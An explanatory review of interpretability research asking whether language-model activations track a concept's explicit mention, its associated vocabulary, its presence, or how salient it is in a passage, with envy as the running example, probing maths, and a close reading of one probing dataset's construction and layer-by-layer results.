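# Whether language models represent how salient a concept is in context or only its explicit mention

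## The question and how a model's activations are read

A large language model takes in text as a series of small pieces and predicts the next piece. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often tell what a passage is about from these numbers alone by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of labelled passages. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in vectors for single words. Later studies have probed for truth, pain and emotion. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, as a first step towards monitoring which concepts a model is processing while it runs.

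A successful probe for envy doesn't show whether the activations track the word, the vocabulary that usually surrounds it, the fact that someone in the text is envious, or how much that envy matters. These can differ, since a text can name envy only in passing or be about envy throughout without using the word.

A concept here is a category, such as envy or ambition, that a passage can express with or without naming it. An explicit mention is a use of the concept's name or a direct synonym. A concept is implied when a reader infers it from a passage that does not name it. Salience is how strongly a passage develops a concept, or how much the concept matters to the passage.

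### Six sentences about envy

Abdelwahab and colleagues define envy as "the feeling of resentment or discontent evoked by another individual's perceived advantage", where the envious person lacks that advantage and wants it. Six invented sentences put the definition to work:

- *Named and central:* Envy of her sister's new house kept Mara awake, and by morning she could not say one kind word about it.
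- *Named in passing:* After a moment's envy of her sister's new house, Mara spent the afternoon showing her how to bleed the radiators.
- *Named and denied:* Mara felt no envy of her sister's new house, and she slept well after the visit.
- *Strongly implied:* Mara counted the windows of her sister's new house, worked out what each had cost, and hoped that the roof would leak.
- *Faintly implied:* Mara counted the windows of her sister's new house, worked out what each had cost, and said, a moment late, that it was lovely.
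- *Absent, similar vocabulary:* Mara counted the windows of her sister's new house, worked out what each had cost, and sent the total to the insurer.

Four accounts differ on what an activation represents about a concept such as envy. The simplest holds that the activation registers only the word "envy" or a synonym. A second adds associated vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that a story about grief shares words with other stories about grief even when "grief" never appears, so a probe could succeed on those shared words alone. He tests this with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The presence account holds that the activation registers whether envy occurs in the passage, however the passage conveys it. The degree account holds that the activation rises and falls with how strongly the passage develops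 envy. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, come close to the degree account when they write that emotion representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 activate in accordance with the emotion's relevance to the present context.

| Sentence | Word | Associated vocabulary | Presence | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and central | high | high | yes | high |
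| Named in passing | high | high | yes | low |
| Named and denied | high | high | no | none felt, though envy is the topic |
| Strongly implied | low | middling | yes | high |
| Faintly implied | low | middling | yes | low |
| Absent, similar vocabulary | low | middling | no | none |

The sentences about the leaking roof and the insurer test whether an activation tracks associated vocabulary or the concept's presence. They share their first sixteen words, so an activation that carries only associated vocabulary should be nearly the same for both, while the presence and degree accounts predict a wide gap. "Leak" and "insurer" still differ, so a real test needs many such pairs and a check on how much of the gap the words alone explain. The denied sentence tests the same distinction in reverse, since it contains the word without the feeling.

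The presence and degree accounts give the same yes-or-no answers throughout the table. They differ only when two sentences both involve envy and one involves more of it, as with the sleepless night and the radiators, or the leaking roof and the late compliment. The second pair is a cleaner comparison because neither sentence names envy and their openings match. The word and vocabulary accounts are the hardest to distinguish with these six sentences. Both rank the sentences containing the word "envy" highest. They differ only on the rest, which the word account ranks level with a sentence about a bus timetable and the vocabulary account ranks somewhat higher.

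The denied sentence is hard to place on the degree account because it is about envy, though nobody in it feels any. It ranks at the bottom on a scale of felt envy, but well above the insurer example on a scale of how much envy matters to the text. Anyone testing the degree account has to choose between these scales beforehand.

The accounts are also compatible. An activation holds thousands of numbers, so it can encode at once whether a concept was mentioned, whether words that usually accompany it appeared, and how salient it is. An experiment can only determine which of these a particular probe's score tracks at a particular layer of a particular model.

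### Salience of a concept, of an entity and of a word

Linguists have studied salience mostly for entities, meaning the people, places and things that a text refers to. In *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, Zeldes and Lin (2025) score an entity's salience from 0 to 5 by counting how many of five summaries of a document mention it. They reason that a summary has little room, so an entity that appears in most of them must be hard to leave out. Because the score does not depend on the wording of the original document, they can use it to test which features of that wording correlate with salience. One likely candidate is the number of times the document mentions the entity.

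Entity salience and concept salience can vary independently. Mara and the house are about equally central to all six sentences, while envy ranges from the main point to irrelevant. The summary test also works, roughly, for concepts. A one-line summary of the leaking-roof sentence would probably use the word "envy", which the sentence lacks, and a summary of the radiator sentence would probably drop it.

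Emphasis on a single word is different from both mention and salience. Zeldes and Lin separate salience in a discourse from prominence within one utterance, which depends on things like word order and grammatical role. "The kids played with a ball in a park" gives prominence to the kids, and a version that opens with the park makes the park more prominent. A crossword answer printed in capitals as ENVY emphasizes the word without developing the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses "salient" in another sense, for a feature along which a dataset's activations vary widely. This doesn't measure how much the feature matters to any one text.

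### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the tokens before it, and the result is that token's activation at that layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues report most of their results on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

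In such a model, a token's activation can reflect only that token and the text before it. The activation for "Envy" at the start of the first sentence, for example, cannot reflect the sleepless night that follows. Researchers who want one vector for a whole passage therefore take either the activation of the last token, which can reflect the full text, or the average over all tokens. Abdelwahab and colleagues try both. Sofroniew and colleagues average over each story from its fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and take most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

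Before the first layer, the average of the token vectors reflects only which tokens occur, so a probe there can track only the word for the concept or vocabulary associated with it. Evidence that the model represents the concept's presence or its degree of salience has to come from what later layers add.

### Directions, probes and AUC

The simplest way to read out a concept needs two averages. One collects the activations of passages with envy and of passages without it, averages each set, and subtracts:

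v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation of the passages with envy and μ₋ the mean of those without. The result v is a concept direction, an arrow in activation space that points from "no envy" towards "envy". To score a new passage with activation h, one projects h onto the arrow:

s = (v · h) / ‖v‖

The dot product v · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of the arrow v. A passage whose activations lie further along that arrow gets a higher score.

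Researchers vary this method in how they label examples and what they contrast. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) labels examples by the model's answers instead of the correct ones, because it studies what the model treats as valid. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories about 171 emotions and subtracted the mean activation across all emotions from the mean for each one. They found that features unrelated to emotion could still affect the scores, so they also removed from each direction the main components of variation among emotionally neutral texts.

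That correction points to a general weakness, which is that the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the passages with envy mention money more often, money is part of the "envy" direction. Marks and Tegmark give an example with true and false statements about cities. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated words, and in plain statements such as "the city of Beijing is in China", close association goes with truth, while in statements with "not" it goes with falsehood. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for plain and negated statements, as they would if the activations represented association. In later layers, the two directions aligned.

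A logistic probe, the other common tool, learns its direction from the labels by trial and correction:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the model unchanged. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Abdelwahab and colleagues read a score above 0.5 as "concept present" and one below 0.5 as "absent".

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions in the same data. If the model's directions for envy and money are not at right angles, for example, text about money slightly shifts the envy score. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel such interference, which improves classification but moves the direction away from the concept's own. In their experiments, the difference of means generalised about as well, and intervening along it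 changed the model's answers more. However, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes cases in which the difference of means fails to find a concept that logistic regression recovers almost perfectly. The same comparison shows how easily a trained probe can reach a perfect score. With 400 training examples in more than 2,000 dimensions, logistic regression ranked held-out examples without error in 67% of cases, compared with 17% for the difference of means.

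The usual measure of that ranking is AUC, also written AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUC depends heavily on which examples are in the test. For example, a detector that outputs 1 when the word "envy" occurs and 0 otherwise has an AUC of 1 when tested on sentences like the sleepless night against sentences like the insurer. The same detector has an AUC of only 0.5 on all six sentences. Four of these involve envy and two don't, which makes eight pairs, and the detector scores the envy sentence higher in two pairs, the same in four and lower in two.

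Even a perfect AUC on all six would not show whether a probe tracks the presence of envy or its degree, because AUC compares positives with negatives and ignores the order among the positives. Testing for degree requires comparing strong envy with faint envy, using the sleepless night and the leaking roof as positives and the radiators and the late compliment as negatives. A probe that tracks only presence would score 0.5 on this test.

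### Certainty and degree

The way a logistic probe is trained gives little reason to read a score of 0.9 as a lot of envy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes logistic regression as aiming to maximise the probability of the correct labels, and in a yes/no dataset the leaking roof and the late compliment both carry the label "yes". Training pushes both scores towards 1 and never rewards the probe for placing one above the other. The score is at best an estimate of how likely the label "yes" is for an activation of this kind, much as a 90% forecast of rain gives the chance of rain and not the amount.

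The radiator sentence shows the difference between certainty and degree most clearly. It leaves no doubt that Mara was envious, but she was only slightly envious, so a score that measures certainty should be close to 1 and a score that measures degree should be low. In a page of bitter brooding, by contrast, the feeling may be strong even though it is unclear whether it is envy or grief.

In ordinary text, certainty and degree tend to rise together, since a passage that dwells on envy also offers more clues to it. A probe trained only on yes/no labels may therefore track degree to some extent. The last step of the formula, which squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1, then hides much of the variation. If w · h + b comes to 2, 4 and 6 for three passages, the scores are 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. Using the unsqueezed number, or a projection onto a concept direction, restores the spread but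 does not turn it into a scale of salience, because the direction still comes from a contrast between "with" and "without". Some linear probes do not produce probabilities directly. One is the support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest gap, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fits its probabilities in a separate step.

Whether a probe score also measures degree is thus an empirical matter, and it takes passages with graded labels to find out.

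### Decoding and use

Even if a probe tracks the degree of envy, the model may not use that information. Belinkov explains that the two are trained separately. The model was trained to predict text, and the probe was trained to predict labels from the model's activations, without regard to how the model uses them. He describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and then measured how well it still predicted words. Removing a property that probes could read very well sometimes had little effect on the model's predictions.

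Two papers from 2026 find the same gap in newer models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features out of thousands. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's true/false answers, while removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. This result comes from one probe on one task, in which the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. But *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also reports that the features behind a probe's score are largely different from those behind the generated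 text in the smaller models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) comes closer to the question of degree by testing whether the strength of a projection predicts behaviour. The concept it studies is whether a gain or loss is still on paper or already settled, which affects how much risk people take afterwards. Walsh and Barkett built a difference-of-means direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it separated new prompts well. But within matched pairs, the difference in projection was almost uncorrelated with the difference in the model's wager (a correlation of 0.07). They also tried steering, adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength, and steering in the opposite direction did not reverse the small average effect. Steering also broke the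 format of many answers, which makes the null result weaker evidence.

Other directions do pass the steering test. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion directions and changed which activities it preferred. This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's output, but it does not show which of the four accounts is correct. Adding a direction that represented only the vocabulary of an emotion to a model's activations could also change what the model writes.

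## What next-word prediction gives a model reason to track

Training scores a language model on the probability it gives to the actual next word. Using anything in the context that affects those probabilities can improve the score, whether or not the text names it. In one version of the earlier example, Mara counts her sister's windows and hopes that the roof will leak. In the other, she counts them and sends the total to the insurer. If the text continues "When her sister rang to say that the boiler had failed, Mara felt", "pleased" is a reasonable guess after the first version, and "sorry" is a better one after the second. Neither version contains the word "envy", but a model that distinguishes Mara's feelings in the two will predict better. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a speaker's intent and tone as similar cases, since both shape a sentence without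 having to appear in it.

Distant text also helps prediction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts, and their guesses suggested to him that uncertainty stops falling after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeated the measurement with language models and found that uncertainty often kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, or several pages. Themes that run across pages could explain part of this drop, but so could names, plots and formatting, and the result doesn't show how much themes help.

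To predict the next word perfectly, a model needs only a summary of that text that yields the same next-word probabilities as the full text, as Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) point out in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*. For numbers drawn from a bell curve with unknown centre and spread, the mean and variance so far are enough. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on such sequences, and simple probes recovered the summary. A probe on the tenth activation also recovered the tenth number perfectly but the first nine only roughly, although the activation was large enough to store them all. If envy works the same way in ordinary text, a model would keep a running estimate of it and could discard the words that suggested it. Such an estimate improves prediction only to the extent that envy affects the words that follow, which may not match how much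 envy matters to a reader.

### Adding up the cues

A small calculation shows how such an estimate could grow. Suppose that 5% of passages of some kind involve envy. The odds are then 1 to 19, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is −2.94. Suppose also that a detail such as counting a sister's windows is three times as likely in a passage with envy as in one without. This number is the cue's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

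log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The word "envy" gets a likelihood ratio of 20 here, which makes it strong but not conclusive evidence, since the word also appears in song titles and denials.

| Evidence in the passage | Odds of envy | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | 5% |
| One cue with ratio 3 | 3 to 19 | −1.85 | 14% |
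| Three such cues | 27 to 19 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Six such cues | 729 to 19 | 3.65 | 97% |
| The word "envy" alone | 20 to 19 | 0.05 | 51% |
| The word and three cues | 540 to 19 | 3.35 | 97% |

By this calculation, explicit mention is one cue among others and counts for slightly less than three weak hints combined. A model that adds up evidence this way would score strongly implied envy higher than a bare mention of it.

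The sum is exact only if the cues are independent once we know whether envy is present. Counting the windows and pricing them tend to go together, so the second detail adds less than its ratio suggests. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the same formula to a model's answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts with up to 128 examples of a pattern of answers, and in their best fit the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models also put more probability on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulated. Both results concern the models' outputs and don't show that the activations hold a running total.

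### From predictions to activations

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive what the activations hold from the prediction task itself. Their starting point is a picture of how text comes about. Hidden concept variables z₁, z₂ and so on, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both the context x and the next word y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

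The sum is over all combinations z of concept values. The variables can depend on one another in any way, but once their values are fixed, the context gives no further information about the next word.

The second premise describes the model. A language model gives each possible next word y a fixed vector g(y) and compares it with the final activation f(x):

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Liu and colleagues assume training has succeeded completely, so these probabilities equal the true ones. The model's log-odds between two candidate words, say "pleased" and "sorry", are then f(x) · (g(pleased) − g(sorry)), which is linear in the activation f(x). The same log-odds also equal, by Bayes' rule, a weighted sum of terms log p(z | x), plus a constant and a remainder. Each log p(z | x) is a log-posterior, the logarithm of the probability of a combination of concepts z given the context x. Its weight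 depends on how much more that combination goes with "pleased" than with "sorry".

Every pair of words supplies one such equation. With as many independent equations as the activation has numbers, one can solve for the activation:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

The matrix A mixes the log-posteriors of the separate concepts into the activation, and b is a constant. If envy is a yes/no variable, the difference between its two log-posteriors is the log-odds in the table above. A linear probe could recover these log-odds as long as it can cancel out the contributions of other concepts.

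### Which assumptions do the work

The theorem has three conditions. The diversity condition is the easiest to accept. It requires enough different next words for the equations to be independent. Liu and colleagues checked it on open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the output vectors of well-chosen words spanned nearly all the available dimensions.

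A second condition is that the context leaves almost no doubt about any of the concepts. The log-posterior of a whole combination of concepts then splits into a sum with one term per concept. *I Predict Therefore I Am* had reached only the combinations, and a linear probe cannot in general extract the posterior for envy alone from those. But the condition excludes many of the passages that matter here. With three cues, the probability of envy is 59%, which leaves 0.98 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. With six cues, 0.17 bits remain. The formula is therefore best supported for clear passages and least supported for faint or ambiguous ones.

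To test this condition, Liu and colleagues trained probes on 27 contrasts between single words, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "actor" and "actress". In the two larger Pythia models, the probes' predictions mostly had less than 0.15 bits of uncertainty, roughly that of a prediction made with 98% confidence. This supports the condition for word forms, but it is little evidence about themes that a reader has to infer from several sentences. Testing one concept at a time also cannot show that all the concepts together are nearly certain, because a hundred concepts with 0.1 bits of uncertainty each can have up to 10 bits jointly.

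The regularity condition is the most troublesome. It is meant to make the remainder vanish by requiring that the probabilities of concepts differ very little from one next word to another. However, the lemma Liu and colleagues use here bounds the weighted sum of log p(z | x), which is the formula's main term. If that term also shrinks to zero, the formula holds only because both sides approach a constant. The proof needs a further argument that the remainder shrinks faster, so the formula is better treated as a well-motivated hypothesis than as an established fact.

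Two other premises matter as much as those in the list. The first is that the context affects the next word only through the concepts, which means the concepts have to include grammar, names and everything else in the context that affects that word. Envy is then one of a great many variables. There may be more of them than the activation has numbers, in which case no linear map can recover them all exactly. The second is that the derivation concerns only the final activation, which the model multiplies with its word vectors, so it does not directly cover the earlier layer from which Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their emotion results.

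### What the accompanying experiments test

Most of the experiments in *Concept Component Analysis* evaluate a method, built on the formula, for separating a model's final activations into concept components without labels. To compare it with sparse autoencoders, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the 27 word contrasts and measured how well the best-matching component correlated with the probe's score. On Pythia-2.8B, the strongest version of their method reached an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for the sparse autoencoders. It also scored higher than the sparse autoencoders on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

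This shows that the method is useful but supports the formula only indirectly. Nobody knows the true posterior of a concept in natural text, so the probe's score is used as a substitute, and the probe uses the same activations as the method under test. Liu and colleagues later added 23 contrasts, including sentiment, politeness and intensity, but these also consist of words or short phrases, such as "happy" and "sad", or "warm" and "hot" for intensity. None of the contrasts uses a passage that implies a concept without naming it.

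Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of missing ground truth by generating synthetic data from five hidden yes/no variables. They trained a model whose activations had only ten numbers, two for each variable, and a linear probe classified the variables with 92% accuracy. This fits the idea that activations hold separate information about each concept, since ten numbers are too few to give each of the 32 possible combinations its own. But a probe could classify a variable correctly even if the activations didn't encode the logarithm of its probability.

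*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports another synthetic experiment, in which transformers learned to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. A linear map recovered the probabilities of those states from the activations, rather than their log-odds. If activations hold the probability of envy in the same way, extra cues soon make little difference to them, just as they make little difference to a logistic probe's score once it is converted to a probability. Going from six cues to nine nearly doubles the log-odds, from 3.65 to 6.94, but barely changes the probability.

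### Presence or share

Even log-odds measure how certain it is that a concept is present, not how prominent it is. Suppose a long letter about a new kitchen contains one frank confession of envy, with a likelihood ratio of 729, which brings the log-odds to 3.65. A letter that is about envy throughout, but so indirectly that it offers only six weak cues, gets the same 3.65.

*From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) contrasts latent class analysis, in which each document belongs to a single hidden class, with a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which each document has hidden shares of several topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. LDA produces every word by picking a topic according to the document's shares and then picking a word from that topic. The kitchen letter might be 2% envy and the brooding letter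 60%, so a reader could be sure that envy is present in both and still know that the shares differ.

Tracking these shares helps a model predict the next word. If the envy topic produces "resent" once in 100 words and the other topics produce it once in 10,000, the word has a probability of about 0.0003 at each point in the kitchen letter and 0.006 in the brooding one. A model that represented only that both letters contain envy would have to give "resent" the same probability in both, so it would predict worse than one that represented the shares.

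Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, made this argument before the log-posterior result. They begin with a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti about sequences whose probability does not depend on their order. For these, predicting the next item amounts to inferring the hidden distribution behind the earlier ones:

p(next word | text so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | text so far) dθ

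Here θ stands for the topic shares, and the integral averages over their possible values. Word order matters in real text, but Zhang and colleagues reason that it matters much less for topics than for grammar.

The first experiment used a small transformer trained on artificial 100-word documents, each a mixture of five topics. A linear probe on its activations identified the largest topic in 83% of documents when one topic tended to dominate, and in 71% when the shares were more even. A control without a language model learned one vector per word directly from the topic labels. It scored higher, at 86% and 79%, so individual words were enough for the task. But probes on the transformer worked well only when it had trained on documents from the same set of topics, which suggests that it had learned something about those topics beyond telling words apart.

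Zhang and colleagues then tested pretrained models on natural text. For Wikipedia articles, probes on GPT-2 Large identified the largest of 20 topics in 88.5% of cases, against 58% for a version of GPT-2 with random weights. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the probes also did better where the model predicted the next word better, as expected if topics are useful because they help prediction. But the reference topic shares for natural text came from LDA, which computes them from word counts. The experiments therefore show that activations hold graded information about a document's vocabulary, but cannot show whether they also capture how much of a passage is about a theme when the passage conveys it in unusual words.

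The log-posterior formula also allows for degree. Its variables can take more than two values, so envy could be "absent", "slight" or "central", and the activations would then hold a log-posterior for each. A probe trained on graded labels could read the log-odds of "central" against "slight". The small transformers that learned to summarize a bell curve show that networks of this type can encode a hidden amount when the data contain one. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models come close enough to the formula's assumptions for inferred themes, and whether they encode the presence of such a theme or its share of the passage. Testing the second question requires passages that leave equally little doubt that envy is present but devote very different amounts of text to it.

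## Matched short passages with the concept present or absent

Abdelwahab and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reveal a concept that a reader has to infer. They collected thousands of passages of one to three sentences for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Half of the passages imply the concept and half are unrelated to it. They trained linear probes on the activations of seven open models with up to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, two sizes of Gemma-2 and four sizes of Qwen2.5.

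The probes that used the whole activation reached 90% to 96% accuracy in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, even though the researchers had removed passages that named the concept. This is weaker evidence that the model infers the concept if the two halves of each dataset also differ in other ways.

### From an old book to a pair of passages

To build the passages, the researchers split books from Project Gutenberg into sentences and randomly picked runs of one to three consecutive sentences. A prompted language model helped them discard runs that were incoherent or not mainly about people. About 30,000 of the remaining runs served as templates, which supply only sentence structure.

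The researchers also drafted a definition of each concept. They had a language model generate examples without the definition, then labelled the examples independently of one another. They added anything their labels had relied on that the draft lacked, and cut features that turned out not to matter. They settled the final wording after two or three rounds. For instance, they defined ambition as "a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status, or result" through effort, skill or courage.

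An OpenAI model then wrote a positive and a negative passage for each template, using separate prompts. For both, the model had to copy the order of subjects and verbs but change the meaning. Both prompts also specified a setting, which rotated so that the passages covered sport, social media, local politics and music. The positive prompt required the concept to be "obvious in the context", while the negative prompt required content irrelevant to the concept and excluded even its opposite.

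One template reads "A key was at last thrown out, amid prayers and imprecations." For the concept of investigation, the generator turned this into the positive passage "A solution was at last discovered, amid hypotheses and failed trials." The negative passage is "A proposal was eventually sent out, amidst cheers and congratulations."

The two passages have the same basic sentence structure, so structure gives a probe little help in telling them apart. But "hypotheses" and "trials" suggest research, while "cheers" and "congratulations" suggest a celebration, so a reader could tell which passage was which from an alphabetical list of its words. The sentences about Mara's leaking roof and the insurer are matched much more closely, since their first sixteen words are the same.

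Finally, a language model prompted with the definition classified every passage as implying the concept or not. The researchers kept only pairs whose two passages received opposite labels. The four resulting datasets each have between 8,296 and 15,350 entries.

A wrong label usually gets through this step only if the generator and the classifier both make an error, for example if the generator includes some envy in a negative passage and the classifier fails to detect it. But both are language models given the same definition, so they may well make errors on the same passages.

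### Checking the labels

To validate the classifier, the researchers compared it with people. Four annotators labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, and they could flag an example as borderline. The researchers measured agreement among the four with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an example, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for both concepts, which is conventionally considered substantial. If the labels split evenly, Pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.75 means that two annotators agreed 87.5% of the time on whether the concept was present.

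The researchers then dropped the examples without a secure majority, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. The classifier's accuracy was 98% on the remaining ambition examples and 93% on the remaining envy examples. A single annotator labelled 500 examples for investigation and 600 for democracy, and the classifier's accuracy was 92% on both sets.

The classifier scored above 90% on every concept, but the figures for ambition and envy cover only the clearer cases. For the other two concepts, nobody measured whether a second annotator would have agreed with the first. The researchers acknowledge that their annotators were students rather than expert linguists and that some examples were quite subjective. In one positive passage for democracy, a woman suggests that "perhaps the online community could decide", which some readers might take for ordinary politeness.

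### Whether the positive passages name the concept

If the positive passages named the concept, a probe could succeed by spotting a single word. The researchers didn't forbid this in their general prompt for positive passages, and they might even have encouraged it by asking for the concept to be obvious. Only for envy did they add instructions to avoid the concept's name, ruling out "envy", "jealousy" and their adjectives. For democracy, they asked the generator to minimise giveaway keywords such as "vote" and "representative". They set no limit on wording for ambition and investigation.

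They then removed explicit mentions by discarding any pair in which either passage contained one of these word stems: "ambit" or "aspir" for ambition, "investigat" or "examin" for investigation, "democra" for democracy, and "env" or "jealous" for envy. A probe that detected only these words would do no better than guessing on the final datasets. For these concepts and models, the 90% accuracy therefore rules out the simplest of the four accounts, in which an activation registers only the concept's name.

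The list of stems is short, though, and the filter lets through related words such as "inquiry", "covet" and "driven". It also lets through words from the definitions, which the generator was given. The word "discontent" appears in the definition of envy and in two of the five positive envy passages that the researchers print as samples, but in none of the five negative ones. Two of the five positive samples for democracy mention "civic engagement". Five samples per concept are too few to estimate how common such words are across thousands of passages, but they show that the filter leaves some associated vocabulary in.

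### Accuracy from layer to layer

The researchers trained each probe on 70% of a dataset, used 10% to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 20%. They trained five probes for each case, and the standard deviation of the results was at most 3 percentage points. The table gives accuracies for probes that read Llama-3-8B's activation at the last token. The small probes in the middle columns had 20, 40 or 80 adjustable parameters rather than one for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation.

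| Concept | Layer 1, all parameters | Layer 15, 20 parameters | Layer 15, 40 parameters | Layer 15, 80 parameters | Layer 15, all parameters | Layer 32, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81% | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Investigation | 83% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 90% | 92% |
| Democracy | 79% | 72% | 74% | 80% | 96% | 95% |
| Envy | 84% | 74% | 82% | 87% | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy rises over the first half of the model and then stays roughly level. The smaller models show the same pattern. At layer 15, full-size probes scored between 88% and 94% on Gemma-2-2B and between 89% and 95% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a sixteenth of Llama's parameters.

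Some of the early rise in scores comes from the probes. At layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, the full-size probe for democracy scored 79%, but a probe with only 80 parameters scored 88%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same two probes scored 68% and 79%. A full-size linear probe can in principle do anything a smaller one can, so its lower score points to a training problem, such as overfitting, rather than missing information. The score for democracy in Llama rises 17 points by layer 15 when measured from the full-size layer-1 probe, but only 8 points when measured from the smaller one.

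More of the rise could come from the model moving information between tokens. The last token of these passages is usually a punctuation mark. Before the first layer, its vector is the same whichever passage it ends, so it carries almost nothing about ambition or envy. Later layers add information from earlier tokens. If accuracy rises at the last token, it may be because the model represents what the words mean together there, or only because traces of the individual words have been gathered in one place.

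Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much information about neighbouring words this gathering adds to a token's activation. They trained a small neural network to name the neighbouring words from a single token's activation in BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions. With activations from before the first layer, the network named an adjacent word correctly at most 12% of the time. With activations from the third layer, it named the following word correctly 62% of the time. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that a probe for grammar might need only the identities of nearby words, which they call the context-only hypothesis, and that any study claiming more should be able to reject this hypothesis.

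In their experiment, exact words became harder to identify with distance, and accuracy peaked at 15% for words three positions away. But a probe for investigation could rely on a trace showing only that some of the passage's words had to do with research, without identifying a particular word such as "hypotheses".

### Ambition before any contextual computation

Abdelwahab and colleagues also averaged the activations of all tokens in a passage. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the averages gave better results than the last token in most layers, though the gap was smaller in the deeper ones. A probe on the average reached 87% at layer 0, where each token still has its fixed starting vector.

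With e₁ to eₙ as the starting vectors of a passage's n tokens, the probe's result before conversion to a probability is:

w · (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n + b = (w · e₁ + … + w · eₙ) / n + b

The probe thus gives every token a fixed score and averages the scores. It is a little more flexible than a list of keywords because related words tend to have similar vectors, so it can score words absent from its training data. But its scores don't capture who wants what, or whether anyone wants anything.

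Most of the accuracy for ambition is therefore available without any of the computation that puts words in context. It might come from differences like those in the printed samples, where start-ups appear in two of the five positive passages, while people in the negative passages look through photo albums or visit a museum.

The other results look more modest when compared with the layer-0 result, which serves as a baseline. The full-size last-token probe scores 81% at layer 1, which is below the baseline, and 92% at layer 32, which is 5 points above it and has over a third fewer errors. Probes on averaged activations from later layers may have improved on the baseline by more.

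Overall accuracy cannot show what the later layers do with passages that mislead the word-based probe. Suppose both probes face the same test passages. The layer-0 probe is right on 87% of them and wrong on 13%. Let a be the accuracy of the layer-32 probe on the first group and h its accuracy on the second:

0.87a + 0.13h = 0.92

If the later probe classifies the whole first group correctly, h is about 0.38, so it corrects about five of every thirteen errors. If it corrects all the errors, a is about 0.91, so it misclassifies some passages that word scores alone would get right. The reported accuracies are consistent with both cases and everything in between. In the first case, the probe might be using vocabulary slightly better than before, while in the second it would have to use quite different information. Comparing the two probes passage by passage would narrow this down, though some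 of the 13% may be mislabeled.

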